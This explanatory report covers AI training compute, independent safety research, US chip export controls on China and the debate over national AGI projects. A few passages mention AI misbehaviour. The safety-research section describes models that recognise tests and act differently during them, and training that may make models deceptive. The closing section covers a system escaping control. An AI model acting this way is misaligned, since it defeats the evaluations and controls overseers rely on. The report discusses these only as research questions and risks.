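- **Precision.** The Nvidia figure matches the chips' speed on 4-bit numbers. A chip can do many more operations a second on short numbers, but they are far too coarse for most physical simulations.
- **Sparsity.** 2,200 exaflops divided by 110,000 chips is 20 petaflops each, which a Blackwell chip reaches only by skipping zeros.
- **Measurement.** TOP500 results come from a completed test, while the Nvidia figure is a theoretical peak.

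Lux's peak speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. It is 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and 0.317 with 64-bit numbers. Lux scored 0.221 exaflops on the TOP500 test.

Horizon's score gives a rough estimate for Solstice because both machines use Blackwell-generation chips. Horizon's 4,000 GPUs scored 0.132 exaflops, so Solstice's 100,000 would score about 3.3 if performance grew in proportion. Solstice would then top the current list, but with only about 1.5 times the present leader's score. Its training speed, with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, would be about 250 exaflops.

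Some accounts credit Solstice with 5,000 exaflops. That is the combined rating of 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, at 50 petaflops each on 4-bit numbers, so the figure may reflect a change of chip. Neither it nor the lower figure is comparable with the TOP500. A slide from Idaho National Laboratory gives the department's supercomputers more than 4,000 low-precision exaflops, which is not comparable with the TOP500 either. Lux contributes about 1% of that total, which almost certainly includes machines that do not exist yet.

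### The best fully open models

Most open-weight models come without their training data, but fully open models include it, along with the training code and saved copies from different stages of training, so that outsiders can study how the model developed. The best-known American series of fully open models is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. In August 2025 NSF promised Ai2 $75 million and Nvidia promised it $77 million to build open models for science.

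The largest version of Olmo 3, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. A training run of that size takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the prices and utilisation used earlier, the final run would need 800,000 chip-hours and cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

Switzerland has gone further with public money. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens and released the model in September 2025.

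| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative allocation of 10,000 H100-hours | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.003% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |
| All of Horizon for 90 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| All of Equinox for 90 days | 8 × 10²⁵ | 16% |
| All of Solstice for 90 days | 8 × 10²⁶ | 160% |

Grok 4 took over 400 times as much compute to train as Olmo 3. Frontier developers increase their training compute fivefold a year, so that gap equals nearly four years of growth. The gap in ability is smaller than four years of progress, because better methods let a small model trained in 2025 outperform one trained with the same compute in 2021. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3 performed close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which was trained on about six times as many tokens. Both were well behind the best closed models of the time.

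Apertus used nearly twice the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 but is a weaker model, so universities lack more than compute. They would also need engineers who have worked on large training runs, and would have to compete with company salaries to hire them.

### What does independent safety research need?

Much safety research can be done without training a new model. A team can test whether a released model gives dangerous advice by querying it through the company's paid service. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so they need its parameters, which they can download if the model is open-weight.

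Some questions do require training. To learn whether a certain kind of text makes a model deceptive, for example, researchers have to train the model twice, with and without that text. This is feasible at small scale. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 10,000-hour allocation would be enough for about 12 such experiments, with two training runs each. Fully open models also help, because researchers can start from a saved copy and change only the last stage of training.

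Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. For example, a model has to be fairly capable before it can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Neither Olmo nor a model trained on Horizon would be a reliable guide to how the newest systems do this, so researchers need access to the companies' own models.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with ordinary access, who see only a model's answers, can miss faults that would show up in its internal workings or under further training. They recommend that auditors also get documents about how the developer built and tested the system. Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the parameters. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises or through a system that runs their experiments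 without releasing the parameters.

Independence is harder to arrange, because a company that grants access voluntarily can choose the researchers, restrict their questions or withdraw the model. Public computing has a milder version of this problem, since NAIRR's donors include companies whose models researchers may want to criticise. Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research told Tech Brew that government funding also needs safeguards, so that officials cannot steer the findings. In her coalition's survey, 85% of respondents considered lack of funding a top barrier to their work.

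A publicly funded frontier run would be outside the companies' control, but its rental cost alone, $320 million to $650 million in the earlier example, is at least nine times the whole NAIRR award. The model would also fall behind within a year or so. For most safety questions, the same money would probably achieve more if spent on many small training experiments and on staff to examine company models in depth. The best argument for a public run is that it would give people outside the companies practical experience of training at that scale, which they can't get from small experiments or from someone else's finished model.

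## What have export controls done to each country's training capacity?

American export controls have made advanced AI chips scarce and expensive in China. By a rough estimate, Chinese developers can afford about half the training compute they could without the controls. American developers have noticed little effect so far. The controls have also helped Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, win customers from Nvidia, although Beijing's own limits on foreign chips contributed too.

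### What the American rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

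Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip handles them twice as fast.

| Date | Limit | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 TPP combined with chip-to-chip links of 600 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | 4,800 TPP whatever the links, and lower limits for dense chips | Nvidia's H20, at about 2,370 TPP |
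| April 2025 | The H20's memory and link speeds | H20s under licence, once the government agreed to grant licences that summer |
| January 2026 | Licences possible below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory speed | Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case |
| November 2026 | 12 million TPP of remote computing per data centre | Smaller rentals abroad |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached its limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia therefore made versions of its best chips with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. Chinese companies could buy these versions, the A800 and H800, until late 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

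BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition. It also began to count performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many small, dense chips. BIS tightened controls on chipmaking tools in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It said the package was meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

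The 2023 rules also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Some exporters came to doubt this, but BIS confirmed it in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Selling the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is better suited to inference than to training. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025.

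President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip that matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The government's charge rose to 25%. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip has to pass through the United States for inspection, where the government collects the charge as an import duty. This may be because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

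BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says the rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the buyer must check its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

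Licensing data are normally secret, but in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. If all the approved chips were at least as fast as an H200, they would total nearly twice the 460,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in China's legal purchases from foreign chipmakers.

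Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved for export. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approved orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi as "not shipped". Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the quarter to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

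### From the diffusion rule to a limit on renting

None of these rules clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips in a country such as Malaysia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited such renting indirectly, by controlling how many chips most countries could buy. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Nineteen low-risk countries could buy almost freely, embargoed ones such as China could buy practically nothing, and the rest had a limit, which for most was about 790 million TPP each through 2027, or 50,000 H100s.

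The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and then took 18 months to replace it. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew a draft in March 2026. The draft would have required foreign operators of clusters with 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips to invest in American data centres as well.

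The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and concentrates on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences, with exceptions for certain American companies or approved buyers.
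- Foreign factories need a licence to hand over advanced chips unless BIS recognises the company that designed them.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would deliver 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 70% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 750 chips at each of 20 unconnected sites, but they would be much more useful for serving users than for training.

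The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing more than the limit to Chinese customers, its operator has to get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to apply, until mid-February 2027. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, so a company like ByteDance could keep renting chips for its video feeds.

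The rule disrupted business within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a report that Samsung and TSMC had halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the rental prices in the first section, that sum would pay for 0.7 to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 20 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

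The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised companies that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over such sales, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

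### What Congress may add

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is still pending. Three others are closer to becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict sales of chipmaking tools and extend American controls to their companies if they refused.

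*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections when the bills entered the defence package in July. American chip companies also object, and their trade association calls tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November by announcing that some of its foreign cloud customers would have to run Nvidia's location-tracking software.

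### China's limits on foreign chips

Chinese companies have also faced restrictions from their own government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials urged companies not to buy it. That September, the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres in China had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Private data centres can still buy foreign chips, subject to import approval.

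When Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted. Regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips, according to two people at those meetings cited by Tom's Hardware. Such a condition would let companies get the chips they need for training while protecting Huawei's sales. Chinese customs turned H200s away in January 2026, although Beijing later approved some purchases.

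The government also makes Chinese chips cheaper to produce and use through the Big Fund and city computing vouchers. Some provinces have reportedly halved electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips, which offsets part of the cost of the chips' higher power consumption.

### Why Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits with short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, uses older machines and repeats some printing steps. This takes longer, fits fewer transistors on each chip and produces more faulty ones.

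Memory is the next constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed right beside the processor, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. Huawei stockpiled it beforehand and has since developed its own high-bandwidth memory.

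Developers must also move from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN. CANN is now open source and supports common tools such as PyTorch, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). The change is still difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

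Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the peak speed of an H100. Its successor, the 960DT, should match the H100's peak speed in early 2027, roughly four years after the H100 went into mass use. It will have much faster memory than the H100 but will be far slower than Nvidia's latest chip, the VR200. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists 4 petaflops on 4-bit numbers for the 960DT and 35 for training on the VR200.

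### Linking 8,192 chips

Huawei has responded by connecting its chips unusually well. In an ordinary cluster, the eight or so chips inside a server exchange data much faster than the servers do with each other. The Atlas 950 extends the fast connections to as many as 8,192 Ascend chips, which can then share memory and work as one computer. Each chip has a connection of about 2 terabytes a second, more than three times the limit in the 2022 export rule. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the delay at each step between chips falls from 2 microseconds to 0.2 microseconds.

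The full system fills 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. At 8 exaflops on 8-bit numbers, it equals about 4,000 H100s:

| System | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 shown in July 2026 (1,024 chips) | 500 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Full Atlas 950 (8,192 chips) | 4,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
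| 25 full Atlas 950s (about 205,000 chips) | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

About 460 of Nvidia's VR200 chips would match the peak speed, on 4-bit numbers, of all 8,192 chips in Huawei's Atlas. The Atlas has far more total memory, over a petabyte, which helps with very large models. It also uses more electricity, and failures are more frequent because it has so many parts.

It is unclear whether anyone runs the full 8,192-chip version of Huawei's Atlas 950. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's website does not list that configuration. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) repeats Huawei's claim to have deployed more than 1,000 linked systems, without giving their sizes.

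Better links also can't make up for a shortage of chips, and Huawei admits that it can't meet demand in China. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. Depending on the mix of chip models, that would be about 290,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents, at most a quarter of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

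### What Chinese developers train on

Most of the leading Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for their largest runs. They use chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled chips, H20s and capacity rented abroad, though few say which. Meituan, an exception, claims to have trained a very large model on Chinese accelerators. Huawei expects many developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, which suggests that few do so yet.

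Foreign data centres have become a large part of China's training capacity. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Its share of training is probably higher, because foreign data centres have newer Nvidia chips. Singh also cites a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The post doesn't settle whether the companies rented the chips abroad, which the rules then generally allowed, or obtained them illegally.

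The United States also restricts some uses of Chinese models. In early 2025, several states and federal bodies, including the Navy and NASA, barred staff from using DeepSeek for work or on official devices. Policymakers have since discussed wider limits on Chinese open-weight models, and a source at a leading Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that the industry was worried. A ban would do little direct damage to training budgets because the models are free to download. But developers could lose paying customers for their online services, and other governments might copy the ban.

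### What a higher chip price does

A hypothetical Chinese developer with $1 billion to spend on chips could buy 32,000 H100-class chips at the American price of about $31,000 each, including servers. That is enough for 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If scarcity doubled the price to $62,000, the same money would buy 16,000 chips, enough for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period.

The loss is smaller if the budget also has to cover the building, which costs about $15,000 per chip whatever the chip's price. Doubling the chip price then raises the cost of each installed chip from $46,000 to $77,000, and the developer loses 40% of its compute. The AI Futures Project estimates a markup of 60% for China, rather than a doubling. At that markup, a budget that covers only chips would buy 38% less compute.

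At the current growth rate of frontier training compute, a developer with half as much compute as a rival is about five months behind, all else being equal. It may also have fewer chips to spare for safety testing.

### Have the controls held China back?

Chinese developers behave as if export controls have limited their training capacity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Exporters asked to ship 3.4 million chips in six months, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock. At the American server price, those chips would cost about $105 billion, roughly the combined capital expenditure projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in 2026. Real demand was probably lower, because companies that expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for more than they need, but it clearly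 exceeded supply.

Part of the American lead in training compute would exist without export controls, because American hyperscalers spend about 7.5 times as much as the large Chinese technology companies. The Institute for Progress puts the lead at 16 to 1. If spending accounts for a factor of 7.5, the controls are the most obvious explanation for the remaining factor of about two.

This is the basis for the rough estimate that China has lost half its training compute. The estimate combines figures from different sources, and American companies may simply devote a larger share of their chips to training than Chinese companies do. The true loss could also be larger, because Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips.

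DeepSeek's strong models, which critics of the controls often cite, are weak evidence against the later rules, because the H800s the company used were legal to buy until late 2023 and as fast as H100s in arithmetic. The 6.5-month gap between the two countries' best models is a better argument for the critics, because it shows that a large disadvantage in chips has so far caused only a modest delay, probably in part because of distillation.

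American developers can get the chips that don't go to China, but this has helped them only slightly, because the 879,000 approved chips equal only about 4% of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chinese retaliation could hurt them more than the controls have helped. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures in November. The chip industry uses gallium, germanium and antimony, and the article also reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire that month.

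### Have they made China self-sufficient sooner?

The former congressman writing in Townhall argues that chip controls have given Chinese suppliers the same opportunity that satellite controls gave foreign manufacturers. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business.

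However, chip self-sufficiency was a state priority in China before the controls. The government set up the Big Fund in 2014 and had expanded it once before the first of these rules. The controls may well have added urgency and money, as the fund's third phase, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second, while the second was 47% larger than the first.

Export controls probably mattered more for demand. Companies such as Alibaba had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's Ascend chips while they could buy Nvidia's. Townhall's figures show Huawei's shipments rising from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and barring foreign chips from state-funded data centres during the same period, so American rules don't explain the whole increase.

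The satellite comparison also leaves out manufacturing. Foreign satellite makers could build what they no longer bought from America, while Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the committee's chair as saying China can't make its own advanced chips without those tools. That goes too far, because SMIC already makes Ascend chips on older machines. But while limits on chip exports encourage Chinese chipmaking to grow, limits on tool exports do slow that growth. If China developed its own advanced lithography, the satellite comparison would be much more persuasive.

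### What evidence would separate the two claims?

The November 2026 rule should provide a good test. If it is enforced, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented capacity from February 2027, and the effect on new models should appear late that year. A gap well above 6.5 months would suggest that access to foreign chips had kept it small, while a stable gap would suggest that efficient methods and Chinese chips can make up for losing that access. The comparison should include difficult tasks on which copying another model's answers helps little.

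A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips would support the self-sufficiency argument, particularly if outsiders could confirm which chips were used, and even more so if the developer had been free to buy Nvidia's. Domestic chips remain an incomplete substitute as long as Chinese companies pay extra for smuggled or rented Nvidia chips.

Comparing chips with industries that the United States has not restricted, such as robots and electric cars, can help show whether the controls increased China's public spending on chips. China has invested heavily in those industries too. If state investment in chips rose much faster than in those industries after October 2022, and especially after each new rule, the controls probably caused some of the increase.

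## Is either government running a national project to build artificial general intelligence?

Neither government appears to be running a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Both support companies that want to build AGI, but in each country many separate institutions control the money, the chips and the decisions. The answer matters because a government that suspects its rival of a secret crash programme has a reason to start its own.

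### What would count as a national project?

People mean different things by AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines it as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher bar. Chinese developers tend to set a lower bar. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, gives their working definition as "smart enough to do human work". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which arguably describes today's chatbots. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

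The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that it cost 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $120 billion, a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe companies as already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

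Unlike these, a government project would have one budget and one command, pool the country's best chips, and keep its results secret.

| Feature | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One budget | No: guidance funds, cities, state firms and private companies all pay | No: companies pay for nearly all frontier training |
| One command | No: ministries, cities and companies have overlapping roles | No: rival companies choose what to train |
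| Pooled chips | No: a national network monitors most AI computing, but many owners control it | No: each developer owns or rents its own clusters |
| Secrecy | Little: several leading models are open-weight | Commercial secrecy, with products on public sale |

### China: adoption, general intelligence or both?

The main evidence about China's aims is AI Plus, a programme to use AI in industry, science, consumer products and public administration. The government began it in 2024 and expanded it in August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Many analysts conclude that Beijing cares mainly about applications. Kam (2026), in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"*, describes start-ups as a means of upgrading industry. On this view, AI will raise productivity only if China deploys it widely in fields where the country is already strong, such as manufacturing and logistics.

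*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that when China published its first national AI plan in 2017, its leaders already thought of AI mostly as specific tools, such as image recognition for surveillance. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $140 billion at recent exchange rates. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (Lovely) compares such targets with an ordinary market forecast of $155 billion for China in 2030. The government would presumably have set a higher target if it had expected machines to do most human work.

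Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disputes this reading. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, he argues that the state pursues adoption and general intelligence together: adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while research at the frontier brings independence from foreign technology. He supports this with national plans, leaders' speeches and local programmes:

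- The 2017 plan lists mathematical models and theory for general AI among its research topics.
- In 2018 President Xi Jinping urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers".
- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which studies agents with core human mental abilities.
- In 2023 Beijing adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including through robotics and brain-inspired systems.
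- In April 2025 Shanghai started its own AGI programme, and Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

The most explicit evidence is local. The Beijing institute exists to work on general intelligence, so the Chinese state has some interest in the subject. Some other local programmes look more like ordinary competition for investment. In Ulanqab, more than 120 companies entered a contest for applications of "general AI". In Anhui province, a similar contest offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects there.

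The evidence from the central government is weaker. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. The term is also absent from the passages Johnson quotes from the 2025 speech and the AI Plus document, which concern large models, AI agents and "AI-native" companies. Johnson treats these as steps towards AGI, and they may be, but a government that only wanted better factories and public services would ask for them too.

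Company leaders are more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. According to a source cited by Jiang, Liang said the company wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These statements show what the companies want, but they are poor evidence of state direction, particularly in DeepSeek's case, since Liang trained his best-known models without state investors.

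State funding doesn't suggest a crash programme either. State investors supplied only a minority of the money DeepSeek has raised, and Liang kept control. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation of long-term state support. If the company needed a rescue, the government could demand much more influence.

In April 2023, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, China's internet regulator proposed requiring all training data and model outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. It softened the rules within months, after companies and scholars objected. Singer and Sheehan see a wider pattern, in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. An American crash programme would make them feel further behind, so on this account it would push them towards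 faster development.

A secret Chinese project can't be ruled out, but a large one would be hard to hide. It would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and the country's leading companies would notice the loss. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which would be a poor place to run a secret state project.

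### The American call for a Manhattan Project

The proposal for an American project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The Commission listed it first among 32 recommendations in a November 2024 report that all 12 members approved. The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give orders for AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill them before others.

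The Commission did not set out a budget, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project and the Moon landings also relied on contractors. Such a programme could leave OpenAI, Google and other AI companies separate, with the government as a very large customer.

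The case for urgency rested on China. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report also described the two countries as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, a much broader claim than Helberg's.

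The Commission's later public work has focused on matters other than the AGI proposal. In November 2025 its top recommendation was a new federal body for export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that its recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies was in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it repeated the AGI proposal. In March 2026 the Commission attributed China's strength to open models and their wide use in factories, logistics and robots, according to Habertürk's Turkish report *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD'yi geride bırakıyor!*. This explanation is closer to the AI Plus view of China than to Helberg's.

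The commission's 2026 annual report also warned that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Military demand for these chips is a concern for the United States, but an army can use them for targeting or intelligence without trying to build AGI.

The Trump administration describes AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and officials have compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. However, the roughly $5 billion committed to Genesis is about 4% of the $120 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

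Congress does not appear to have created the programme the Commission proposed, and the US government does not own the leading developers. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) still discussed federal stakes in AI companies as a possibility. Measured by state ownership, China is slightly closer to a national project, since its government already owns a small part of DeepSeek.

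### Would a national project be self-defeating?

Supporters of an American project argue that superintelligence would let the first country to build it dominate all others, so a democracy had better be first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise about military power for the sake of argument, and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous:

1. If superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival.
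2. They would have strong reasons to steal the technology or attack the project. A limited strike on data centres or chip factories might seem less risky to them than waiting.
3. Secrecy could prevent this, but the project's power use, supply chains and staff would give it away. A rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.
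4. A system that overtakes every army must improve very fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. If it escaped control, the damage would be on the same scale as its power.
5. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same, a situation they call a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

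Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected scores are:

- holding back: 10*p*
- racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold is low only because winning alone is worth just 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the government would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always score better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

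Supporters of a national project can object that Katzke and Futerman undervalue victory. A government may well prefer winning to mutual restraint if it trusts its engineers to control the system and its courts to hold them to account. The dispute then depends on how likely war, loss of control and abuse of power are, and nobody has good estimates of these.

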